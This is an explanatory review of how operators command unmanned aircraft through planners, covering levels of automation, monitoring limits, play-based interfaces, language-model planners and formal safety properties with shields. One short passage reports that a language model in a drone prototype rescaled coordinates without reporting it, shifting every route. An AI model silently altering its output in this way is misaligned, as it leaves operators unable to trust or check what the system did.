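# Human-automation errors in supervising unmanned aircraft: high-level commands, workload and missed safety properties

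## How one person commands unmanned aircraft through a planner

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board, but people on the ground still decide where it goes and what it does, usually through software. An autopilot on the aircraft holds it steady and flies it to the next waypoint, a set of coordinates along the route. Some systems also have a planner, which works out the waypoints from a more general instruction, such as an order to keep watch on a road. The operator gives that instruction and supervises the result. With a good enough planner, one operator can direct several aircraft at once.

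The arrangement takes a lot of work off the operator, but it also makes one kind of mistake more likely than in hand flying. The operator gives an order that sounds harmless, the planner carries it out by a route that breaks a safety rule, and nobody notices until the aircraft is already there. How often this happens and why are questions for human factors, the study of how people work with machines and the errors that result.

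### One instruction, from operator to aircraft

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes a common set-up in which an operator works at a ground control station that exchanges messages with the aircraft's autopilot over a communication link. To keep a location under observation without a planner, the operator lays out the route waypoint by waypoint and alters it by hand when the sensors show something unexpected. With a planner, the operator names only the task and the place. In one of the paper's worked examples, the aircraft is at waypoint 3 and the operator orders it to monitor waypoint 12. The planner turns this into orders to fly to waypoint 11, fly to waypoint 12 and loiter there.

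Software then translates each order from the station's message format into the autopilot's, and the link carries it to the aircraft. The autopilot receives one waypoint per step and steers toward it.

The aircraft sends back its position, heading, airspeed and battery level, along with imagery from its sensors. None of this describes the plan, so the operator can see that the aircraft has reached waypoint 11 without learning why the planner chose that waypoint or where it will send the aircraft after waypoint 12. A station can also draw the planned route on the map, but only if it is designed to do so.

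"Planner" can also refer to several components. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual layout in self-driving cars, where a mission planner computes the overall route, a behavioural planner makes local decisions such as whether to proceed through a junction, and a trajectory planner turns each decision into a path for the controller to follow. According to the paper, unmanned aircraft have much the same components. An operator's single instruction may therefore pass through several programs, possibly from different suppliers, before the aircraft moves.

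### Why one aircraft has needed several people

For most of their history, unmanned aircraft have needed more operators than aircraft. The Predator and the Shadow, two American military types, each needed a crew of two (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*).

Cummings and colleagues describe the operator's work as a set of nested control loops. The innermost loop is motion control, which keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which means reaching waypoints on time and staying out of threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost is the mission itself, in which the operator reads the sensors and decides how to respond. The operator also monitors the health of the aircraft's systems alongside all three loops, but only when there is attention to spare. The outer loops depend on the inner ones,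 because the aircraft has to stay in flight to navigate or carry out its mission. An operator who has to fly by hand therefore spends most of their attention on the innermost loop and divides the rest among the other tasks. Cummings and colleagues blame numerous Predator crashes on operators who ran out of attention or spent it on the wrong loop, but they say so only in passing and do not analyse the crashes.

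Armed forces want each operator to control several aircraft mostly because people are scarce and expensive. The Pentagon's 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft called for research into the conditions under which one pilot might do this. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) expected battlefields with hundreds of unmanned vehicles and about as many crewed ones. They considered it desirable to give each operator several vehicles, even though that would add to an already heavy workload.

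One person can command unmanned aircraft through a planner only if software takes over the inner loops that control the aircraft's motion. Cummings and colleagues compared nine experimental set-ups in which one person controlled one or more vehicles, or directed air traffic. They found that all nine had fully automated motion control, and that the researchers who ran them had hardly thought this worth discussing. Some organisations still insisted that a person "fly" the aircraft, which Cummings and colleagues regarded as a cultural problem rather than a technical one.

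### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Once software handles the inner loops, the operator's job is supervisory control. Cummings and colleagues take their definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: a person interacts with a computer from time to time, giving commands to a process connected to it and receiving feedback from that process. A supervisor may therefore go for minutes without touching anything, unlike a pilot flying by hand, who corrects the aircraft continuously.

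Chen and colleagues, also following Sheridan, divide the supervisor's job into five roles: planning before switching on the automation, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the outcome. They observe that the need for monitoring and intervention depends on how good the planning and instruction were. For example, if an operator leaves out a safety rule when instructing the automation, and the software doesn't supply it, the operator has to catch the consequences while monitoring, perhaps with three other aircraft on the screen.

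Supervision comes in degrees. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a ten-level scale in work on the remote control of undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built it into a more general framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Chen and colleagues give the following version of the scale.

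| Level | Division of work between computer and operator |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator makes every decision and takes every action, without help |
| 2 | The computer sets out all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time |
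| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and determines whether to inform the operator at all |
| 10 | The computer acts alone and ignores the operator |

An operator who flies an aircraft by hand from the ground and works out every turn unaided is at level 1. Cummings and colleagues describe a system for unmanned combat aircraft at level 5, in the middle of the scale. The software proposes a plan, including targets and routes, and the operator accepts it, rejects it or submits another. Level 5 is called "management by consent", and level 6 is called "management by exception".

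The U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works* describes a more highly automated system, used in crewed aircraft. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain profile. As soon as the two touch, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. It acts without anyone's approval, which puts it at about level 7. But the pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time, so the system does not fit well in the category that Cummings and colleagues made by merging levels 7 to 10, in which the human has no part in the decision.

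The scale is also rough because an aircraft as a whole seldom has one level of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four stages of a task (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), and the ten levels describe the selection of decisions and actions. Cummings and colleagues rated motion control, navigation and mission management separately for each experiment, but warned that they had assigned the ratings after the fact, to studies designed to answer other questions.

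Rating the loops separately makes it easier to place the planner. In the example of the watched location, the planner sends its waypoints straight to the autopilot, so navigation is at level 7 or above, while the operator alone still chooses the mission. If the station showed the route first and waited for approval, navigation would drop to level 5, and the operator could catch a bad route before the aircraft flew it. But the operator would also have to review every plan from every aircraft, and Cummings and colleagues report that performance under management by consent can fall sharply as workload rises.

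### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

Supervising automation can be hard, even for an operator who only has to watch. Bainbridge (1983) made this point in *Ironies of Automation*, decades before anyone seriously tried to put one person in charge of a group of drones. Her examples came mainly from process plants, with some from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him whatever they could not work out how to automate. He can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks to which nobody has given much thought, along with the duty to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

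One reason people monitor badly is that their attention fades. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Rare faults therefore need automatic alarms, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm has failed. She adds that making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

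Bainbridge's other reason applies even to someone who never gets bored. Designers use a computer for certain decisions because it can make them better than a person, taking more factors into account and working faster. They then ask a person to check its decisions. That person cannot repeat the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asks on what basis people can accept or refuse the computer's decisions if their own judgement was not good enough to make them, and she concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

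Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without use and the operator needs time to build a picture of the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor of several aircraft who turns to one of them because something is wrong has far less time. The supervisor also can't simply shut the process down. Bainbridge gives an aircraft in the air as an example of a process that someone must stabilise instead.

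The vigilance argument applies to planners on a long, quiet surveillance flight, but it applies poorly to a busy mission with five aircraft, where too much is happening. The argument about checking a superior computer applies to both, although checking a route against a stated rule is much easier than finding the best route. An operator who could not have planned the flight may still see at a glance that it crosses a red box on the map. Checking becomes nearly impossible when the rule concerns timing or sequence, or when nobody has stated it.

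Bainbridge's second section is about ways to support the operator who remains after automation. She suggests, among other things, that where an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. A recent response, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), defends the operator more strongly. It objects to treating variation in human performance as a liability to control, and argues that few of the field's usual remedies would work without that variation. This is a good reason not to count only the errors of people who supervise unmanned aircraft, since an operator who overlooks a restricted zone may also notice something the planner's designers did not think to include.

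### The claim of 2016

A high-level command states a task and leaves its execution to the planner. In a paper first published in 2016, Humphrey and colleagues write that an operator issuing such a command for an unmanned aircraft "might neglect required safety properties" because of too heavy a workload, fatigue, or an incomplete understanding of how the planner will carry out the command. A safety property is, roughly, a condition that the aircraft can violate within a finite number of steps, after which nothing it does can undo the violation. One example in the paper requires the aircraft to leave a restricted zone within two time steps.

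The planner, like the operator, might neglect the properties, either because of software errors or by design, for example if its makers never built in a particular rule. Waypoint messages could also be corrupted by the software that translates them between the station's format and the autopilot's, or during transmission over the communication link.

An operator's omission of a restricted zone does no harm if the planner has the zone in its own database and routes round it. The omission affects the flight only if the planner also fails to account for the same safety property. Accidents of this type will therefore usually have both a human cause and a software cause, and an investigator who stops at "operator error" will miss the second. Translation and transmission faults, by contrast, can spoil a command that both operator and planner got right.

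Software errors can also arise from interactions between components that are each straightforward. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a path planner, a safety system that braked when the car strayed too far from its path and too near an obstacle, and a controller that limited steering at low speed. In a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit pushed the car off its path, the safety system slowed it, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further, so the car could get stuck at the corner. An operator who understood each component well might still not have predicted this.

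The 2016 passage is weak evidence. Humphrey and colleagues support the general statement that errors occur in this kind of arrangement by citing a study by Chen and Barnes of operators supervising several robots. For the statement that controlling several vehicles is demanding, they cite work by Donmez, Nehme and Cummings on modelling workload. The sentence with the three causes follows as an illustration and has no citation. Humphrey and colleagues tested no operators. Their experiments measured how long a computer needed to construct a shield, a program that replaces unsafe waypoints during flight, for maps of 8, 15 and 31 waypoints. The times ranged from about half a second to 690 seconds.

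They did not need to know which causes of error are common, because a shield corrects an unsafe waypoint in the same way whether a tired operator, a badly designed planner or a noisy radio link produced it. Anyone choosing between remedies does need to know, because each remedy addresses a different cause. Fewer aircraft per operator would help with workload, shorter shifts with fatigue, and better training or displays with a poor understanding of the planner, but none of these would help with a corrupted message. The word "might" also makes the claim very hard to refute. A proper test would have operators command a planner under stated safety properties, vary one cause at a time, and count the violations they miss.

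## What a high-level command leaves to the planner

The planner has to fill in whatever the operator's command leaves out, which can be a little or a lot. An order to watch a bridge leaves the planner to choose the route, while an order to watch the river also leaves it to choose which bridge to watch, which aircraft to use and how long to watch.

### Five ways to order the same flight

Suppose an operator wants to watch a road bridge from 14:00 to 15:00, and a hospital with a no-fly zone around it lies between the airfield and the bridge. The operator can enter waypoints, assign a task to an aircraft, or call a play, a named template for a type of mission. Some planners also let the operator adjust the objective, the formula used to score possible plans. If the planner includes a language model, the operator can write the command as a sentence.

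| Form of command | What the operator states | What the planner decides | Where someone has to record the no-fly zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | "Fly to A, B and C, then loiter at D until 15:00" | Nothing; the autopilot steers from point to point | In the route itself, which the operator has to draw round the zone |
| Task | "Aircraft 2, watch the bridge from 14:00 to 15:00" | The route and the take-off time | In the planner's map, or as a prohibition attached to the task |
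| Named play | "Overwatch at the bridge, 14:00 to 15:00" | The aircraft, the route, and any steps the template leaves open | In the planner's map or the template, or as a prohibition added for this flight |
| Adjustable objective | "Unbroken coverage of the bridge counts most, saving fuel counts less" | The aircraft, route and timing, and how much of one aim to give up for another | As a fixed limit that no score can override |
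| Free natural language | "Keep an eye on the bridge this afternoon and stay away from the hospital" | What the words mean (which bridge, what hours, how far away), then the whole plan | In the planner's map or in a check outside the language model, since the model may not turn the words into the right coordinates |

An operator who remembers the hospital can protect it by drawing the waypoints around it. The other four forms of command leave the route to software, so remembering the hospital helps only if the planner is told about it.

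An adjustable objective creates another risk, because the planner may accept a penalty in exchange for a larger reward. It totals the points for each plan it considers and picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose each minute of watching the bridge earns 10 points and each minute inside the zone costs 30. The direct route allows eight more minutes of watching but spends two minutes inside the zone. It gains 80 points and loses 60, so the planner sends the aircraft over the hospital. A larger penalty makes this rarer but still possible. Under a hard constraint, the planner discards every plan that enters the zone, whatever its score.

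Operators still need a way to steer a planner's priorities. Planners allocate work and find routes faster than people can, but according to *The impact of human-automation collaboration in decentralized multiple unmanned vehicle control*, they can be brittle and unable to respond to emergent events.

### Playbook

Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and several colleagues developed the idea of named plays into an interface called Playbook. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller compares it to a sports team's playbook. The coach names a play, and the players, who have all learned it, work out their own moves within it. Miller calls this delegation, in which the supervisor stays responsible for the outcome and gives the subordinate limited authority over how to reach it.

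In a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft, the operator first chooses one of three plays, such as "airfield denial", an attack on an enemy airfield. The operator then marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map, and either picks the aircraft or leaves that to the planner. When the operator presses "Finish Plan", the planner fills in the rest, so as few as five selections can produce a complete plan for several aircraft. The planner works from a task model, which specifies that an airfield denial consists of flying in, attacking and flying out, perhaps with a strike on air defences before or during the attack. It breaks these steps down until the aircraft's control software can execute each one. If no plan works, for example because the target is beyond fuel range, the planner reports that.

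The operator can also open any step and specify it in more detail, for example by choosing between formation and dispersed flight or by setting individual waypoints.

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction: a goal to reach, a plan to follow, things to avoid, things to include, and a policy for weighing outcomes. A no-fly zone is a thing to avoid, and the prototype did not yet accept instructions of that kind. An operator could require the aircraft to pass a certain point but could not order, in Miller's example, "do NOT fly through this valley". Miller expected that supporting such orders would need little more than an addition to the interface and a planner that respected them. Without them, the operator would have had to set waypoints around the valley, losing much of the time that the play saves.

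Evidence on how well operators do with plays is modest. Miller describes his systems as proofs of concept that had not yet been rigorously tested with people, but he cites experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which a delegation interface improved performance in RoboFlag, a game where one person supervises several robots. The U.S. Air Force tried a related design, FLEX-IT, which lets an operator move between flying by hand with throttle and stick and calling a play aloud. Nineteen operators of unmanned aircraft worked through storyboards and a demonstration, and their ratings and comments were favourable (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013, in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*). They especially liked how easily they could take control and give it back. Ratings like these show that operators would accept such a system, but not how often they would miss a bad route.

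### IMPACT

The Air Force Research Laboratory later led work on a larger system built around plays. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, describe a prototype control station that lets one operator direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. Its software allocates vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action.

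The operator's work starts with an event in the defence of a military base. In *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management* (Frost, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019), the event arrives in a chat window, and a software agent turns it into a task with icons for the necessary actions. The operator often responds by calling a play. According to *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022), if the play sends a vehicle to a building, the planner finds a route that takes no-fly zones into account, and a separate program alerts the operator if the vehicle is going to be late. The operator therefore doesn't have to remember the no-fly zones at every call, as long as someone has entered them in the planner's data.

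Eight people tested IMPACT's interface against a baseline in simulation. Each completed four hour-long trials with twelve vehicles, responding to base-defence tasks at two levels of mission complexity. They performed better with IMPACT's interface and preferred it. This is better evidence than ratings of a demonstration, but the sample was small, and a comparison of two interfaces cannot show how much of the improvement came from the plays.

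In a later evaluation of the task display, Frost, Ruff and Behymer report that critical information was not accessible enough, and they recommend putting important details of each vehicle's task at the top level. This weakness comes with abstraction, because an operator who thinks in terms of plays may not open the layer where a problem is visible.

### A planner that also makes proposals

Playbook's planner waits until the operator hands over a plan. In mixed-initiative planning, the software may also start the exchange. Strenzke and Schulte's *The MMP* describes such a system from the Bundeswehr University Munich. A helicopter commander in a simulated cockpit carries troops to a landing zone while directing three unmanned aircraft that scout the route ahead. The commander gives each aircraft tasks one at a time, such as taking off, reconnoitring a route or keeping an object under surveillance.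 An aircraft can insert a mandatory task that the commander has skipped.

An assistant program normally stays silent. If it detects or anticipates a mistake, it reports the problem, for instance that the first aircraft needs a follow-up task. The commander can then ask for a proposal and accept or reject it.

To judge the commander's plan, the assistant runs two copies of the planner. One keeps the tasks entered so far and completes the plan around them, to guess what the commander intends. The other ignores those tasks and plans from the mission order alone. Strenzke and Schulte intended a later version to compare the two plans routinely and offer its own whenever it was better by a large enough margin. The version they tested did this only in special cases. In one example, the commander's plan was better than the one the planner had found after 16 seconds of computing, so ignoring the commander's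 tasks does not always produce a better plan. Both copies also use the same mission order and map, so if a no-fly zone is missing from these, comparing the plans will not reveal it.

The system has hard constraints, such as the hours when a flight corridor is open, and soft ones that a plan can break for a penalty. Some of the planner's configurations exclude landing at a site that no aircraft has reconnoitred. Others allow it with a very high penalty, so a plan can in principle include it.

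Four German Army helicopter pilots flew two training missions with the assistant, then two test missions without it and two with it. They thought its proposals were rather useful and slightly lowered workload. In *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, Strenzke (2019) reports experiments with eight Army aviators, who judged the planner's advice more useful than hindering. Strenzke relies mainly on their opinions because eight people were too few for firm statistics.

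Strenzke and Schulte also criticise predefined plays. Someone has to define a joint manoeuvre by several aircraft before an operator can call it, and a fast-changing mission may need one that nobody has defined. Their planner instead combines basic actions into a completely new plan for each request. The new plan can differ from the last one in many respects and confuse the operator. Strenzke and Schulte say this happened rarely, because the planner had to keep the tasks the commander had already entered. A play is less flexible, but an operator who has used it many times has a fair idea of what the aircraft will do.

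### Time saved and predictability lost

More abstract commands take less time to give. In one of the Air Force's intermediate forms, the operator bends a line on the map, called the "noodle", to set an aircraft's path for the near future. Ruff and Calhoun report that operators usually needed less than a minute to do this, and estimate that it takes about 90% less attention than flying the same path by hand.

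Operators can lose part of the time saved if they have to check a route they did not draw. In another of the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, participants re-routed one or three simulated aircraft at three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid's suggestions. An operator who skips that check keeps the time saved but depends entirely on the planner. Parasuraman and Miller (2006), who advocate delegation, acknowledge in *Delegation Interfaces* that automation can add to workload and training and impair situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on. Miller also concedes that delegating to a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate can cause more work than it saves.

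Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, argue that delegation to automation should aim for all the flexibility that a human supervisor has, so the operator need not choose one level of abstraction for everything. In the bridge example, the operator could fix the waypoints near the hospital and leave the rest of the flight to the planner. This helps an operator who knows where the danger is, but it does much less for one who has forgotten the hospital or wrongly believes that the planner has it on its map, since neither has a reason to intervene.

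Choosing how much to delegate also takes effort. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which participants sometimes set the automation level of an image-analysis task themselves and sometimes let software that tracked their performance set it. When participants set the level, they did slightly better on a separate change-detection task, perhaps because choosing kept them alert, but they took slightly longer on the images. Highly extraverted participants chose a level at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants preferred to give consent first.

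Supervising a larger fleet can leave operators less attention for adjusting each drone's plan. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting city buildings in seven-minute sessions. Through a mixed-reality headset, the pilots could leave a drone to its automatic inspection, edit its waypoints or fly it by hand. They intervened more with 5 drones and relied more on the automation with 15. One pilot explained that with a small fleet he could change waypoints to finish the smaller buildings early, but with a large one he had little attention left for anything except keeping everyone safe. Another placed waypoints before take-off to avoid trouble later. With only six participants, the result is exploratory, but it suggests that operators may stop using the finer controls when they have the most plans to check.

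### Language models as planners

A language model lets the operator skip the menus. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns one sentence into routes for up to five drones. The operator might write, "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire." A language model at the ground station infers what to inspect, and a model that can read images marks up to 15 points on an older aerial map. The system shows these points to the operator. Ordinary software then divides them among the drones using a method meant to keep the longest route short, and a small model checks each drone's camera frames for signs of fire.

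In an earlier prototype, the language model itself wrote the code for the routes. One model rescaled the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. The operator's command and the map were both correct, but the drones would have flown to the wrong places. Sautenkov and colleagues therefore moved route calculation into fixed software that the language model can call but not rewrite.

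The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions, or 95.7%. In 5 of the 11 failures, the planner had put no point near the incident. In the other 6, a drone flew over it and the onboard model failed to report it. Successful missions still left the operator with many frames to review. A mission typically returned 37 frames, and in the wildfire missions a median of only 57% showed the fire.

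These missions did not test safety rules, because the simulation had no obstacles, wind or battery limits, and the route software has no input for a no-fly zone. The display would also be little help in avoiding one, because the operator sees the inspection points before the software has joined them into routes. A route can cross the hospital's no-fly zone even if the points it connects are outside it.

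No people took part in the missions, and Sautenkov and colleagues state that everything they say about operators is a hypothesis. Each type of incident had one fixed request, so the missions do not show what happens when a hurried operator phrases something ambiguously. *FleetScape* did involve pilots, but a conventional path-finding algorithm flew their drones, so it does not show this either. Sautenkov and colleagues plan a user study comparing written instructions with manual waypoint planning, which will measure planning time, workload and how many errors operators detect.

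## What a safety property is and how a command comes to violate it

Computer scientists call a rule against entering a hospital's no-fly zone a safety property, because once an aircraft enters the zone, nothing it does later can undo the violation. An order to photograph a bridge, with no deadline, is a liveness property. The aircraft never definitely fails to carry it out, because it could still take the picture later.

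### Safety, liveness, goals and preferences

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise for computer programs, and it carries over to flights. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (if the run ends, the last state repeats for ever). A property is a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. Write σ for a whole flight, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any continuation. Then P is a safety property if, for every flight σ that violates P:

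there is a number i such that, for every β, the flight σᵢβ also violates P.

Every violation of a safety property has happened by some identifiable step, and nothing after that step can repair it. With a liveness property, any finite sequence of steps can still be continued in at least one way that satisfies the property.

"Safety" in this sense describes the form of a rule, which need not have anything to do with harm. Alpern and Schneider give first-come-first-served as an example of a safety property, though breaking it seldom hurts anyone. "The aircraft eventually lands" is a liveness property, even though it matters a great deal.

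A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the operator wants a photograph by 15:00 and does not have it by then, the aircraft has permanently failed. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) uses this conversion to make requirements that something eventually happen enforceable. Many orders mix the two forms. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property, so an order to stay out of a corridor until clearance arrives splits into a ban on entering early and a requirement that clearance arrive.

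A mission goal is the outcome the operator sends the aircraft to achieve, and it can take either form. In Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, avoiding collisions and obeying speed limits are safety properties, and the goal is to eventually visit a checkpoint.

Preferences rank only the plans that satisfy the rules. *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, 2014) ranks plans for several aircraft by the longest path that any one aircraft flies. A longer path makes a plan worse, but it breaks no rule. A planner that only penalizes entering a no-fly zone therefore treats a safety property as a preference.

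### Six rules on one map

Humphrey and colleagues (2016) test their software on a surveillance mission over a map with 15 numbered locations. The map comes from *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016), which describes road surveillance by a partly autonomous aircraft. The map contains three tall buildings, a restricted operating zone, the path of a possible adversary, and two ground sensors that report nearby targets. Radio links are reliable in one large region and less reliable outside it. Time advances one step per waypoint.

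| Rule | What it requires | What someone checking it has to keep track of |
|---|---|---|
| Connected waypoints | The aircraft flies only to directly connected locations | The current location and its connections |
| Communication | It does not stay where communication is less reliable | Whether communication is less reliable at its current location |
| Restricted zone | It leaves the zone within two steps | How many steps it has spent inside |
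| Adversary's path | It visits locations on the path at most once in any three steps | Its visits during the last two steps |
| Ground sensors | After a report it reaches location 1 (first sensor) or one of locations 5 to 8 (second sensor) within seven steps | The time since each report, and the distance |
| Low battery | After a warning it reaches the landing site at location 14 within ten steps | The time since the warning, and the distance home |

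The sensor and battery rules are safety properties because they set deadlines, although they resemble goals in requiring the aircraft to go somewhere. An operator can check the rules about connected waypoints and communication using only the map, the aircraft's current position and its next waypoint. The other four rules depend on what happened earlier, which the aircraft's position on the map does not show.

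### The restricted-zone rule in symbols

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens along a sequence of steps. Let z stand for "the aircraft is in the restricted zone". One way to write the rule is:

□(z → (○¬z ∨ ○○¬z))

The sign ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and the arrow means "if … then". The circle means "at the next step", so two circles mean "two steps from now". The square means "at every step of the flight". The whole formula means that, at every step, if the aircraft is in the zone, it is outside at the next step or the one after. A complete ban on entering the zone would be a shorter formula, □¬z. A goal uses a diamond, which means "at some step". If w stands for "the aircraft is at location 12", then ◇w is the order to reach location 12 eventually.

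Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu expect that operators will not know this notation, and they leave open how operators should state their rules instead.

Software can check the rule with a safety automaton, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and may change state at each step. Humphrey and colleagues represent all six rules this way, and the restricted-zone rule needs only four states.

| Current state | Next waypoint outside the zone | Next waypoint inside the zone |
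|---|---|---|
| Outside | Outside | One step inside |
| One step inside | Outside | Two steps inside |
| Two steps inside | Outside | Error |
| Error | Error | Error |

No transition leads out of the error state, which corresponds to the part of the definition about violations that nothing can repair.

Some rules need far more states. On the 15-location map, the automaton for connected waypoints has 16 states, one for each location and one for errors. Adding the communication and restricted-zone rules brings the total to 19. Combining connected waypoints with only the low-battery rule takes 115 states, because the automaton must track both the aircraft's position and a ten-step countdown. A computer can easily track the countdown, but an operator with several aircraft would have to remember a separate countdown for each one that is low on battery.

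### How a reasonable order breaks the rule

In the paper's example, the aircraft is at location 3, outside the zone, with orders to monitor location 12. The planner sends it to location 11, inside the zone, and the automaton moves to "one step inside". The planner then sends the aircraft to location 12, also inside, for a second step. The next order is to loiter at 12, which would be a third step in the zone, so the automaton moves to "error".

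Humphrey and colleagues regard the operator's command as sensible. An operator who wants to watch a place in the zone would like to say so and leave the details to the planner, expecting the aircraft to leave when it has to and return when it can. As far as the zone rule is concerned, a planner could manage that by keeping the aircraft inside for two steps out of every three. The planner in the example takes the order literally. (The shield that Humphrey and colleagues propose would replace the order to loiter with a waypoint outside the zone.)

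An operator might miss this even with the route on the screen. The line from 3 through 11 to 12 enters the red box, which is allowed. The problem is how long the aircraft stays there, and an ordinary route display shows that poorly.

The orders to fly to locations 11 and 12 did not make the violation unavoidable, because the aircraft could still have left the zone in time. If every connection from 12 had led to another location in the zone, the order to fly to 12 would already have made it unavoidable.

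### When an order is wrong before the violation shows

The gap between the bad order and the visible violation can be much longer under the low-battery rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, the battery warning comes on when the aircraft is six steps from the landing site. The operator wants another look at a building three steps further out, and the planner sends the aircraft there.

| Steps since the warning | Steps left | Steps from the landing site | Can the aircraft still arrive in time? |
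|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Yes, with four steps to spare |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | Yes, with two to spare |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | Yes, with none to spare |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | No |

The third waypoint makes a violation unavoidable, although the violation doesn't occur until seven steps later. Even if the aircraft turns round at once, it will still be two steps from home when the deadline passes. An alarm that sounded only at the violation would come seven steps too late.

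Könighofer and colleagues call an order like the third waypoint a wrong output. To define it, they model the mission as a game between two players. At each step the environment moves first, for example by turning on the battery warning or sending a sensor report. The operator and planner, whom the 2016 paper treats as a single system, then choose the next waypoint. The winning region is the set of states from which they can keep every rule for the rest of the flight, whatever the environment does. An output is wrong if it takes the aircraft out of the winning region.

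By this definition, the operator's command and the planner's waypoints can go wrong at different times. The trip to the building and back takes twelve steps, three out and nine back, so adding up the steps would have been enough to reject the command immediately. But the waypoints for the first two steps were not wrong, because the operator could still have cancelled the trip. Checking the whole command therefore gives an earlier warning than checking each waypoint as it comes.

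The definition also covers commands that turn out to be harmless. Suppose a location is eight steps from location 1, where the first ground sensor stands. If that sensor made a report, the aircraft would have only seven steps to reach it, which is too few. The aircraft's starting location is therefore outside the winning region even if the sensor never reports anything. An operator who has good reason to expect no reports may find an objection to flying there pedantic.

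The winning region also depends on the model of the flight. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues caution that formal guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu's planning model uses steps of 60 seconds and ignores acceleration. A strong headwind could make a leg of the route take longer than one step, so an aircraft with no steps to spare would miss its deadline even though it was still safe in the model.

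### Four ways to miss a rule

Humphrey and colleagues suggest workload, fatigue and an incomplete understanding of the planner as causes, but these don't settle what the operator knew about the rule when giving the command. There are four main possibilities.

A command can violate a safety property because nobody stated the rule. For example, the authorities may have closed some airspace that morning without anyone telling the operator or updating the planner's map. A subtler problem arises when someone states a weaker rule than they intended. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu give the example of an operator who wants aircraft to visit waypoints 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The obvious formula, ◇(w₁ ∧ ◇(w₂ ∧ ◇w₃)), where ∧ means "and", requires a visit to 1, then 2, then 3, but it also accepts a flight that goes to 2 first, then 1, 2 and 3. If the operator needed the aircraft to avoid waypoint 2 until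 after visiting waypoint 1, the formula doesn't enforce that rule, although it appears to.

The operator may also have known the rule but forgotten it. For example, they read about the zone at the briefing but did not think of it an hour later while dealing with a sensor report.

Alternatively, the operator remembers the rule but assumes that the planner handles it. This is the most natural reading of the loiter example. The psychologist James Reason describes a similar assumption at sea in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. Under the ship's reporting system, the master assumed that the doors were shut unless someone reported otherwise, and nobody had. He had no direct way to check, and management had earlier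 refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge. An operator who hears nothing from a planner is in much the same position, since the planner may have checked the route against the zone or may have no record of the zone.

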